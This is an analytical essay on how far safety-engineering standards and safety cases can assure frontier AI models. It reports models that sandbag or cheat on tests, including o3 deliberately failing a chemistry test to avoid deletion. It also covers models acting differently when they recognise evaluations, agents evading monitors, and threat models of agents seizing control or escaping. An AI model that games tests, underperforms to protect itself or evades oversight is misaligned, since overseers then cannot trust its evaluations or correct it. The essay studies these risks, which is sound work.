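One commenter agreed that nobody yet knows how to stop AI systems from becoming adversarial, and that strong safety cases will be hard to make until somebody does. But the commenter saw this as a gap in researchers' current abilities, not a fixed property of the field. If alignment research succeeded, AI engineers wouldn't have to consider whether their models were plotting against them, just as aircraft engineers don't have to consider this about a wing. Shlegeris conceded that he had assumed the model would be adversarial, and that a safety case might in theory never need to treat it that way.

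This reply shows that Shlegeris's argument depends on the current state of alignment research. It doesn't help anyone who has to judge a model now, while researchers still lack the skill. It also doesn't address hostile users, who will try to misuse a model however well aligned it is.

The same commenter also said that there may not be time to become as sure about transformative AI as people typically are about a single aeroplane. The commenter found this horrifying, and thought the comparison worth making because it shows the gap in confidence. Shlegeris agreed that the situation was horrifying and inconsistent with how cautiously people treat aircraft.

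That exchange matters most for the critique because it separates two uses of the aviation comparison, as a source of methods and as a benchmark for how much confidence to require before people's lives depend on a machine. Shlegeris's argument counts against borrowing the methods. Someone could accept all of it and still hold AI companies to aviation's benchmark, in which case the lack of suitable methods is a reason for more caution. His argument is therefore a weak defence of company frameworks, though he did not offer it as one.

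Another participant proposed insider-threat work as a closer comparison. A bank can't prove that every cashier is honest, so it limits what each one can reach, requires two signatures for large payments and audits the books. This approach suits an opaque model that has legitimate access to a company's systems, but the assurance is much weaker than in aviation. Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris's, thought a safety case for very powerful black-box models might reduce the risk to about 1–5%.

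The comparison with a bank is imperfect. A bank can count on fear of prison to deter its cashiers, but a company can't count on that with a model. Cashiers also differ in character, whereas a company may run thousands of copies of the same model. If one copy is inclined to steal, the others probably are too, so having one copy check another's work gives less protection than a second cashier's signature. But the company can test its model in the same situation a thousand times and examine its internal workings, which a bank can't do with a cashier.

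Someone else asked why safety cases couldn't include adversaries, since the general idea seemed easy to adapt. The reply was that industries facing high-stakes attackers don't generally have to give positive evidence that the risk is below a threshold, so advocates of safety cases can't cite standard practice. If that is right, the critics' appeal to proven methods is weaker for misuse and for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A society could still start requiring such evidence.

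### When the model can recognise the test

Safety assurance relies on behaviour under test to predict behaviour in use. A relief valve opens at the same pressure whether or not it is being inspected, but a language model can pick up signs that it is being tested and may then behave differently. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness.

In *Evaluation Awareness*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, O'Brien explains that the problem affects two kinds of test. Capability tests measure what a model can do, and a model might deliberately do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do, and a model might behave better on them than it would in use. Both have happened in experiments. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent testing group, OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry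 test with a hidden note warning that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then submitted a failing set.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never in tests it recognises, and it recognises 90% of tests. An evaluator who runs 3,000 tests will see about 3 failures instead of 30, and will estimate the failure rate at 0.1% rather than 1%. If the model recognises every test, the evaluator will see no failures, however many tests they run.

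When a model suspects it is being tested, its misbehaviour is more reliable evidence than its good behaviour. After an incident in one of their own tests, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advised evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the people it harms are simulated. Evaluation awareness therefore most weakens the claim that a safety case needs, which is that the model behaved well and will continue to.

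### How often models suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model follows the goals its developers intend. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings by 凤凰网科技, gives the same figure.

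AISI described its approach to such tests in April, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four frontier models the role of coding assistant inside an AI lab and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research, but confirmed none. The tests behind the December figure may have been set up differently.

The 96% counts every case in which the model considered that it might be under test, including any in which it dismissed the idea or behaved exactly as it would have otherwise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for how far a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. This property matters more for assurance, because an invariant model's results would still be good evidence even if it suspected a test every time.

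Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring this. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. It had in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema complains, however, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour or in which direction, so nobody can correct the test results for it.

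*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released alongside Mythos 5.2, using a task that tempts models to cheat. When the prompt began with an extra line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice warns that it is tentative. But a developer could easily make the same comparison for every important test and publish the results.

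Counting how often a model mentions being tested is not enough to show how often it recognizes a test. According to O'Brien, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer evaluations (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, compares how often the model voices suspicion in tests and in real use, and cautions that silence does not prove the model is unaware. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more prevalent than Anthropic believes.

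Evaluation awareness may not be a single quantity, either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring it in openly available models and found that the results were barely correlated. A model can be good at telling tests from real use without being especially sensitive to whether a request is framed as a safety matter. A figure such as 96% therefore describes one kind of awareness in one test.

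Some outside reviewers have concluded that watching a model's behaviour is not enough for the most serious decisions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities needed to scheme. The reviewers built counter-cases, structured arguments that a safety case fails. In one, they objected that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, that its tests of the model's awareness of its own situation were narrow, and that its tests of stealth were less independent than their number suggested. In the same counter-case, they drew on experience in safety-critical industries to argue that behavioural tests of a black-box model can't by themselves justify a high-stakes release. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) likewise warns that models' awareness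 of their situation increasingly affects tests for deception, and asks for access to models' internal workings.

These reviewers use safety engineering's tools to expose the problem. A structured argument can't make a model's good behaviour in tests more informative, but it forces the developer to state that the conclusion depends on that behaviour.

### Precedents in established practice

The car industry has already dealt with a product that behaved differently when tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and fully switched on the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had already found a gap between test and road emissions by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment,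 and the European Union later added an on-road test to its approval process.

AI developers have begun to build something similar. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared conventional tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with simulated deployment, which aims to reproduce real use before release. Conventional alignment tests produced signs of awareness roughly 100 to 1,000 times more often than real traffic did. Simulated deployment produced them at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic.

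That is a large improvement, but it works best for common behaviour. A car pollutes every minute its engine runs, so one long drive exposes the cheat. A model that would sabotage research only when the stakes were high and nobody seemed to be watching might complete millions of ordinary tasks without doing anything suspicious. An evaluator has to stage that rare situation to see how the model would act, and the model can recognise the situation as a test. When AISI made its test environment more realistic, models could no longer reliably tell real deployment data from ordinary tasks run in that environment. But when asked, they could still tell alignment tests from harmless real use, because the tasks themselves were different.

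The Volkswagen case also involved people who had written the software on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and prosecutors could charge those responsible. But evaluation awareness can appear in a language model without developers programming it in, and they cannot remove it by deleting a line of code.

Security assurance cases are a better match for hostile users. They apply the structure of a safety case to a security claim, such as "no outsider can read the patients' records". Whoever writes the case lists the routes an attacker could take, argues that each one is blocked, and supports the argument with design reviews and attempted break-ins. Shlegeris knew of the idea and dismissed it as experimental and not generally recommended. Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato (2020), in *Security Assurance Cases*, also call the approach emerging, but report that it was gaining significant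 traction after the success of assurance cases in safety. By the time Shlegeris wrote, at least one large industry had gone beyond experiments. In 2021, ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, called for carmakers to produce a cybersecurity case.

A security case rarely supports a failure probability like 1 in 10,000, because attackers choose when and how to attack. Its conclusion holds only for attackers of an assumed skill level, and it can fail as soon as someone invents a new technique. An AI developer could write a security case for misuse that states how skilled and persistent an attacker the safeguards should withstand, and revise it when a new attack appears.

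Safety engineers have also worked on combining safety and security, under the name security-informed safety. They take an existing safety case and ask what an attacker could do to each claim in it. If the argument relies on two pumps failing independently, for instance, they check whether one stolen password would give access to both. The same question applies to AI safeguards. A model's training and a monitoring program are not independent barriers if the monitor is a copy of the same model, though a developer may count them as two.

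None of these practices was designed for a system that is both the suspected attacker and the main source of evidence about itself. The insider-threat approach avoids part of that difficulty by testing the safeguards instead of the model's intentions. In a control evaluation, which Redwood Research helped develop, a team assumes the model is hostile, plays the model's role as well as it can, and measures how often its attacks get past the monitoring. O'Brien notes that evaluation awareness matters much less here, because the result doesn't depend on the model revealing what it would do. The method still requires attackers at least as good as the model, and a model that helps plan the attacks may hold back.

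The safeguards also have to keep working as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent. Many are weakening, some faster than the team expected. A control evaluation of one model is therefore poor evidence about its successor, and a developer that relies on this approach has to repeat the work for each new model.

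## Could any existing standard certify a general-purpose model?

Another reply to the critique is that no frontier model has a safety certificate, but no existing standard could provide one. If so, it makes little sense to fault developers for lacking one. IEC 61508 is the best standard to check this claim against, because Khlaaf and West cite its safety integrity levels as the kind of measure that developers' claims lack, and because standards in the chemical, rail and machinery industries build on it.

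### How certification under IEC 61508 works

A typical system under IEC 61508 is an electronic trip that cuts the feed to a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes a life cycle of 16 phases, from first concept to decommissioning.

Engineers start by analysing the hazards of the equipment without its safety systems. Suppose they estimate that the pressure will run out of control once in 10 years, and a burst is tolerable at most once in 20,000 years. They have to cut the risk by a factor of 2,000. A mechanical relief valve cuts it by a factor of 10, so the electronic trip must cut it by a further factor of 200. The trip may therefore fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed, a probability of 0.005, which falls in the SIL 2 band.

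| Level | Chance of failing when needed (needed less than once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (needed more often, or constantly) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

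The SIL in the example applies to one safety function, "cut the feed when the pressure is too high", and not to the reactor, the plant or the computer that runs the trip. Nobody can work out what SIL a computer needs until they know what it has to do and what happens if it fails.

Khlaaf and West describe SILs as an example of risk thresholds, which is slightly imprecise. A SIL follows from an earlier decision about how much risk is tolerable. A draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), explicitly leaves the choice of level for each function to others. A developer that adopted the standard would still need someone to decide how much harm is tolerable.

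Once the trip has its SIL, the engineers design it using techniques that the standard grades by level. For hardware, they can estimate failure rates from records of similar parts. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and the IEC draft acknowledges that nobody can in general put a probability on those mistakes. The standard therefore lets a manufacturer claim the target failure rate if it has met all the requirements for that level. For newly written code, for example, the standard highly recommends a language without features that are hard to verify, such as recursion. At SIL 3 and 4, it adds automated checks of error-prone code. The main evidence that the software is reliable is thus how the engineers developed it.

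The team verifies the result of each phase against the specification that went into it, and validates the finished system on site. Independent assessors then examine whether the methods were appropriate and whether the team overlooked anything. The process industry's version of the standard requires one such assessment before start-up. IEC does no certification itself, so manufacturers usually hire an outside company, such as exida or one of the German TÜV firms. Once the system is running, the plant's staff record failures and recalculate the trip's reliability, and they may have to revisit the hazard analysis even for a new pressure setting.

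### What the standard allows for AI

A general-purpose model fails at the first step because it has no safety function to allocate a SIL to. If a company gave it a safety function, such as deciding when to trip the reactor, the development techniques would be the obstacle.

Lundteigen says the current edition, from 2010, does not permit AI. But *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the software part lists AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The 2010 text does not ban AI outright, because the entry covers only AI that corrects faults, and a manufacturer may use a technique that is not recommended if it can justify this to the assessor.

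In practice, the standard comes close to ruling out trained models, for reasons that Lundteigen sets out. It calls for a correct specification, but a trained model's specification is only implicit in its training data. It also calls for freedom from design faults, but nobody can review a trained network line by line. Finally, it favours simplicity and predictable behaviour, and a trained network is neither simple nor predictable.

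Engineers once had similar doubts about software. Until the 1980s, safety systems used electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety professionals objected that their logic was opaque, that faults could stay hidden for years and that programs were too easy to change. The first edition of IEC 61508 appeared in 1998, after years of joint work by industry. It shows that a standard can catch up with a technology, but IEC 61508 did so partly by restricting safety software to forms that people can check. Developers of frontier models have no comparable way to simplify a model without losing what customers pay for.

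A third edition is nearly finished. Its draft general requirements use three classes of AI technology from a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The draft applies to class I, and to class II when combined with further requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not list class III software, although engineers may apply SILs to the hardware that runs it. The draft software part released for comment by BSI, Britain's standards body, is less clear about class III.

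Voting on the final text of the general requirements closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's 2026 listing under the same title, which still shows the edition as in development. The 61508 Association, an industry body, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date on its *Standards Development* page.

### Why testing does not fill the gap

If how a model was developed can't support a claim of reliability, its performance in testing might. Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability *p*, independently of every other demand. The chance that it handles *n* demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*). A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* needs this chance to be no more than 5%. That takes about 3/*p* demands without a failure, because e⁻³ is about 0.05.

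SIL 1 therefore needs about 30 demands in a row without a failure, SIL 2 needs 300 and SIL 3 needs 3,000. SIL 4 requires a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, so it needs 30,000 demands without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure.

Testing takes much longer for functions in constant use. Showing that a system has fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour takes 300 million hours of running, or about 34,000 years. Aviation is stricter still, allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) converts to one in about 114,000 years of flying. Showing this by testing would take three times as long.

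Two papers from 1993 worked out the consequences for software. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that someone who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, and has no other evidence about it, should give it only about an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote, a popular workaround, does not solve the problem. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and testing for that would also take impossibly long.

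AI developers have an enormous volume of use to draw on, which the makers of aircraft software lacked in 1993. At 100 million requests a day, a model handles 30,000 in under half a minute. A million copies running in parallel accumulate 300 million hours in less than two weeks. But this experience is much weaker evidence than its volume suggests.

The arithmetic covers only the mix of requests that the tester sampled. If a model fails on every patient record longer than 200 pages, and such records make up one in a million of its ordinary requests, it has a 97% chance of handling 30,000 ordinary requests without a failure. It would still fail on every patient in a chronic illness ward where all the records are that long.

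Many failures also go unnoticed. A summary that omits an allergy looks like any other summary, whereas a reactor trip that fails leaves a burst vessel. If users notice and report only 1 failure in 100, then 30,000 requests without a complaint are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1%, rather than the 0.01% that would apply if they reported every failure. A better estimate requires someone to check the summaries. A pharmacist spending five minutes on each of the 30,000 would need 2,500 hours, more than a year's work.

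Attackers also choose their prompts deliberately rather than at random. If one phrasing in a billion gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, an attacker needs to find it only once and can then reuse it.

Finally, the system keeps changing, and strictly speaking the count goes back to zero with each new version, because a retrained model may fail where its predecessor did not. Makers of medical devices may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device, but Ziosi and colleagues note that the relevant standard requires them to evaluate systematically how the differences could affect hazards. Ziosi and colleagues find it unclear whether AI companies do this when they rely on results from comparable models.

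These objections are weaker for a narrow job with modest requirements. A hospital could draw 300 records at random from its own files, and a pharmacist could check the model's summaries of them in 25 hours. If all 300 were correct, the result would support a failure rate below 1 in 100 for that version of the model, at that hospital, on records like those. Statistical testing of this kind is feasible only once someone has fixed the operating context, though an assessor following IEC 61508 would still want evidence about the design.

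### What the newer documents cover

Standards bodies have been working on AI for several years, so the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is not the last word.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, which dates from January 2024, is the most informative of the newer documents. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. It concerns AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Its three classes depend on what engineers can show:

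- Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. A simple linear formula with parameters that an engineer chose by hand would qualify.
- Class II is AI for which those standards are not enough, but for which engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary reduction in risk.
- Class III is AI for which no such methods were known when the report came out.

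One product can span several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may belong in class I, while the trained network is more likely to fall in class II or III. The report does not classify large language models by name, but it describes difficulties they raise. Development may begin with vague goals, and a vague specification can undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because nobody can define a safety function without knowing what the system should do. A model meant to answer whatever people ask seems to belong in class III. Nobody can certify a product to TR 5469, however, because it is a technical report that contains guidance, not requirements.

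The requirements are supposed to come from the TS 22440 series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which has separate parts for requirements, guidance and worked examples. The examples were still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. BSI says the series applies to all types of AI technology, with details on machine learning, so it doesn't exclude general-purpose models by type. But it deals with AI in relation to safety functions, and a model on general release has no safety function. The series could help a company that wants to use a language model in a protective system.

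ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) extends the car industry's existing safety engineering to AI in road vehicles and includes a section on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less consensus than a full standard. It applies to a general-purpose model only if a carmaker builds the model into a vehicle, and only to what the model does in that vehicle.

UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) is an American standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It looks the most adaptable of these documents because it requires a safety case but does not prescribe how engineers must build the product. Assessors check whether the case covers a long list of topics thoroughly. But the standard gives little help with the hardest part, arguing that a learned component is reliable, and a 2019 draft included a warning that conformance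 does not guarantee a safe vehicle. A model developer could borrow the structure but would still have to choose a product and an operating environment for the case to cover.

Other standards apply to the organisation rather than the product. In October 2025, Ziosi, who also led the 2026 review of open problems, and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with such standards. The main ones were ISO 31000, which sets out how any organisation should manage risk, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI.

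Ziosi and colleagues found that the company frameworks have features that general risk management standards mostly lack, such as stress tests by outsiders and early warning signs that trigger deeper testing. The standards are better at making an organisation explain its decisions. They call for a definition of risk, reasons for the chosen criteria and a systematic search for risks, whereas the frameworks tend to start from a fixed list of catastrophes. The frameworks also rarely connect test results to the likelihood and severity of harm, so a reader can't tell whether the thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research represent similar levels of risk.

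The comparison supports the developers' reply on certification. The standards rely on an organisation knowing what its system is for, and Ziosi and colleagues accept that it remains uncertain how to apply this to a model with no single use. They add that the standards are often abstract, were not designed for frontier AI and change slowly (ISO reviews its standards every five years).

ISO 31000 only offers guidance on managing risk, so a company could follow it in full and still have no certificate for its model. Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how they manage their AI work, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certification. The certificate shows that a company has certain processes in place, but not that any particular model is acceptably safe.

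### Certifying the application

The reply is therefore correct about a model taken by itself. Khlaaf and West would agree, since they point out that aviation authorities never certify a "generic" vehicle. They disagree with developers about what follows from this, including whether a model that nobody can certify should be on the market at all. Developers treat the missing certificate as an excuse, while the critics treat it as a reason to stop making general claims of safety.

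The critics propose certifying each application instead. Engineers can analyse the hazards of a hospital's summarising tool and may be able to design out the worst ones. If ordinary software copies the allergy field into each summary, that software performs the safety function, and IEC 61508 can readily be applied to it.

This works by taking the model out of the safety function. Where the function needs the model's judgement, specifying the application is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a contractor could completely specify the purpose and environment of a system that picks military targets from intercepted messages, and still have no accepted way to show that the model can tell a fighter from a cousin with the same name. Khlaaf and West argue that models trained for general tasks add failure modes that engineers then have to address. That is a good reason to use a narrower model,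 but narrower models are also learned, and the established standards had no settled method for learned models.

Application-level certification covers accidents in the uses that somebody has analysed, but not what people do with the same model elsewhere. A certificate for a hospital's use of the model would not protect against a criminal who opens an account with the developer and asks for help with a cyberattack.

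### Certifying the model as a component

The car industry has a procedure for parts whose final use is unknown. Under ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a "safety element out of context" before any carmaker has chosen it. A chip maker might assume that its chip will stay below 125°C and that the car will switch to a backup within 10 milliseconds of a fault signal. It derives safety requirements from these assumptions, designs the chip to meet those requirements and gives its customers both the assumptions and the requirements. Each carmaker then has to check that the assumptions hold in its own vehicle. If one doesn't, the carmaker must change the design or have the chip reassessed.

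Aviation authorities similarly issue type certificates for engines and propellers as well as for whole aircraft, and one certified engine can go into several aircraft designs. A general-purpose model is more like an engine than a vehicle, which makes the example of the "generic" vehicle less decisive than Khlaaf and West suggest. But an engine's certificate includes operating limits, and it doesn't allow anyone to fly an uncertified aircraft. The IEC draft takes the same approach to electronics. Manufacturers can apply it to part of a safety function, but that part alone gets no final SIL.

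A developer could offer a model on these terms. For medical summaries, it might state that it tested one fixed version on English records of up to 50 pages and assumed that a clinician would read every summary. It could also promise notice before changing the version. A hospital with records in Welsh would know that the developer's results don't apply to it. This would be an improvement on a general score, and it requires no advance in the science of neural networks.

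However, the chip maker can also specify what the chip does when the assumptions hold. A model's developer can't do this with the same confidence, because the model may respond badly to an unusual record that satisfies every stated condition. The component route therefore addresses mismatches between what the developer tested and how a business uses the model, but not faults inside the model. It also depends on a competent customer to check the assumptions. When the developer sells access directly to the public, nobody checks them, and a person who intends harm will ignore them.

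### Certifying a limiter around the model

The remaining option is to leave the model uncertified and put a certified limiter around it. Under TR 5469, if engineers separate an AI system from the safety function so thoroughly that the AI cannot affect it, they can apply existing standards to that function whatever the AI's class, including class III. The checker that Doshi and colleagues placed between a calendar agent and its tools works on the same principle, although nobody has certified it.

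Suppose a language model controls the temperature of a reactor, and an independent trip cuts the heating at 180°C. The trip is simple, and engineers know how to certify it. They don't need to understand the model, provided it can't reprogram the trip, alter the sensor or persuade an operator to switch the trip off.

They do need to know how often the model will push the temperature to the limit. TR 5469 puts AI that changes the demand on a safety system in a separate category from AI that has no effect on it, and the difference can be large. Suppose staff inspect the trip once a year, and it has on average a 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of order at any moment. If an ordinary controller lets the temperature reach the limit once in 10 years, an accident happens about once in 10,000 years. If the model lets it happen every week, almost any breakdown of the trip will lead to an accident before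 the next inspection. The accident rate then approaches the trip's own breakdown rate of once in 500 years, which is 20 times the rate with the ordinary controller and the same trip.

A hostile model is harder to guard against because it would look for ways to cause harm that the limiter doesn't prevent. It could keep the temperature at a safe 150°C and add the wrong chemical. The third edition of IEC 61508 will not solve this problem. It requires engineers to consider malicious action in the hazard analysis but, according to IEC, sets no further requirements for dealing with it and refers them to security standards.

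Limiters work best where a dangerous action must pass through a few channels that ordinary software can check. A bank can cap the payments an agent makes, and a laboratory can require a physical key before a synthesis machine runs. Limiters are also promising for an AI company's own use of its models, because the company decides which computers an agent can reach and who may approve its changes. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the context of internal deployment is well defined, even though it may create severe risks.

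This approach helps least with the misuse that company frameworks prioritize. When a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the dangerous output is text, and no simple program can reliably tell it from a legitimate answer to a biology student. TR 5469 acknowledges that a technical supervisor is sometimes not feasible, for example when the decisions are highly complex. Developers therefore use other AI models to screen requests and answers. These filters can stop much misuse, but they are also learned systems that adversaries try to defeat, so certifying them would raise the same problems as certifying the model itself.

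## Does the critique imply that nothing may be deployed?

If no standard can certify a general-purpose model by itself, a defender of the developers can turn that fact against the critics. On this reply, the critique proves too much, because anyone who followed it would have to withdraw every chatbot now in use. The argument has five steps:

1. Nobody may deploy a system without first certifying it to an established safety standard.
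2. Nobody can certify a general-purpose model to any such standard.
3. Therefore nobody may deploy a general-purpose model.
4. That is absurd.
5. Therefore the requirement to certify is wrong.

The nearest thing to a published version of this argument comes from an opponent, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) summarises a talk in which he said that companies respond to proposed limits on risk by saying they don't know how to comply with any such limit, so nobody may set one. Russell thinks the public would never accept this from the makers of medicines or nuclear power stations. He imagines an aviation industry that breeds giant birds instead of building planes. The birds keep eating the passengers,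 and the breeders can't guarantee anything because they don't know how the birds work.

Russell's paraphrase may be unfair to the companies, and the five-step version is harder to laugh off.

### Where the argument can be stopped

The critics Khlaaf and West want safety-critical and defence systems to comply with assurance frameworks, which is a much narrower demand than certifying everything. Established assurance doesn't always depend on certificates either. The British duty to reduce risk applies even where no standard exists yet. Word processors aren't certified to IEC 61508, because nobody relies on them to prevent injuries.

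A defender can repair the argument by replacing "certifying it" with "giving adequate grounds for calling it acceptably safe". This version is stronger because Khlaaf and West themselves hold that assessing "general" safety would be intractable. If a general release needs such an assessment and nobody can make one, general release is ruled out.

The second premise, that nobody can certify a general-purpose model, is true only of the model by itself. The ban in step 3 would therefore not cover a hospital tool that uses such a model but runs its safety functions on ordinary software. The premise also describes the methods available in 2026, which may improve.

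Whether a ban would be absurd depends on the model. It would be absurd to withdraw a tool for drafting letters because nobody can calculate its failure rate. But societies often keep products that people want off the market until somebody has shown that they are safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. He wants regulators to speed this up, but he doesn't conclude that they should stop asking for proof.

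Even if all its premises were true, the argument would refute only the rule that every system needs a certificate. A critic could still defend a rule against deploying the most dangerous systems, a rule that requires assurance only in safety-critical uses, or a rule that requires more proof when the possible harm is greater.

### Withholding the most dangerous systems

Russell accepts much of the conclusion that the reply calls absurd. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told a US Senate forum that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. He conceded that "safe" is too vague a requirement. As a minimum, he proposed requiring developers to prove that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing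 classified information or defaming real people, though this would not show that the system is harmless.

An ordinary chatbot would fail this minimum along with a self-replicating agent, because no known method can prove that a large language model will never defame anyone. Russell seems prepared to accept that. In the 2026 talk he suggested that training giant opaque networks may not be a feasible way to build systems that need safety guarantees. But a critic who wants to avoid the charge of absurdity needs a narrower rule.

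In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Russell, propose that the law should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. These agents are designed to choose whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. The proposal rests on the difficulty of testing them safely. A valid test of whether a very capable agent would escape human control has to give it a real chance to escape, and the agent might then escape. A fake chance is safer, but the test proves little if the agent recognises that the chance is fake.

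Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the reasoning on the Center for AI Policy podcast. He said researchers might publish hundreds of papers showing that they can trick the best agents of the day into revealing themselves, and none of it would apply to the first agent that saw through the trick. He would relax the ban once researchers knew how to build such agents safely.

Cohen expects these agents to be dangerous because an agent that maximises a reward would do best by seizing control of the reward and removing anyone who might take it back. This follows only if the agent understands the world at least as well as people do, has some way of overpowering them, and treats tampering with its reward as possibly worthwhile. Cohen finds the last assumption less plausible for humans, many of whom would refuse a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, and a trained model might be more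 like humans in this respect. But the testing dilemma does not depend on this theory, because it arises with any agent that could both escape and recognise a test.

The ban would cover few systems at first, if any. When Cohen gave the interview, he thought that chatbots got their abilities from imitating human text and were only weak reward-seekers. That may be changing. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of misalignment incidents in 2026. The class is also hard to define in law, because legislators would need some proxy for ability, and Cohen expects that proxy to cover harmless systems too. Developers could reply that their own model cannot escape, in which case its willingness to do so matters much less.

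Another argument for withholding is based on the size of the possible harm. Collman, Rogero and Brewer make it in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI. The views in the series are those of its named authors only. They point out that a bridge can fail disastrously without killing a billion people, and that its builders can estimate the worst case in advance. Frontier developers can't, and some of their own leaders talk about human extinction. They also observe that society tolerated mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before the three-point seat belt, and could learn slowly because car crashes don't end civilisation. They think a developer should estimate the total risk it imposes and stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefit.

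Collman and colleagues also believe that superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. They are partly right to say that readers with milder fears can still accept their case. But being unable to bound the harm isn't enough to justify a ban, because nobody could have bounded the harm from the early internet either. A ban needs a positive reason to think this particular model could cause extreme harm. Tests of abilities in biology and hacking can provide that reason for some models, but not for most.

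### Requiring assurance only in safety-critical uses

Khlaaf and West's position is closest to a rule that governs how a model is used. Under such a rule, a company could sell a letter-drafting tool without a certificate, but a contractor could not build the same model into a command-and-control system until somebody had assured it for that use.

The argument then fails at its first step, because certification is no longer a condition of every deployment, and the position that remains is not absurd. Some officials already hold similar views. Khlaaf and West cite Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models have inherent security vulnerabilities and did not recommend them for operational use.

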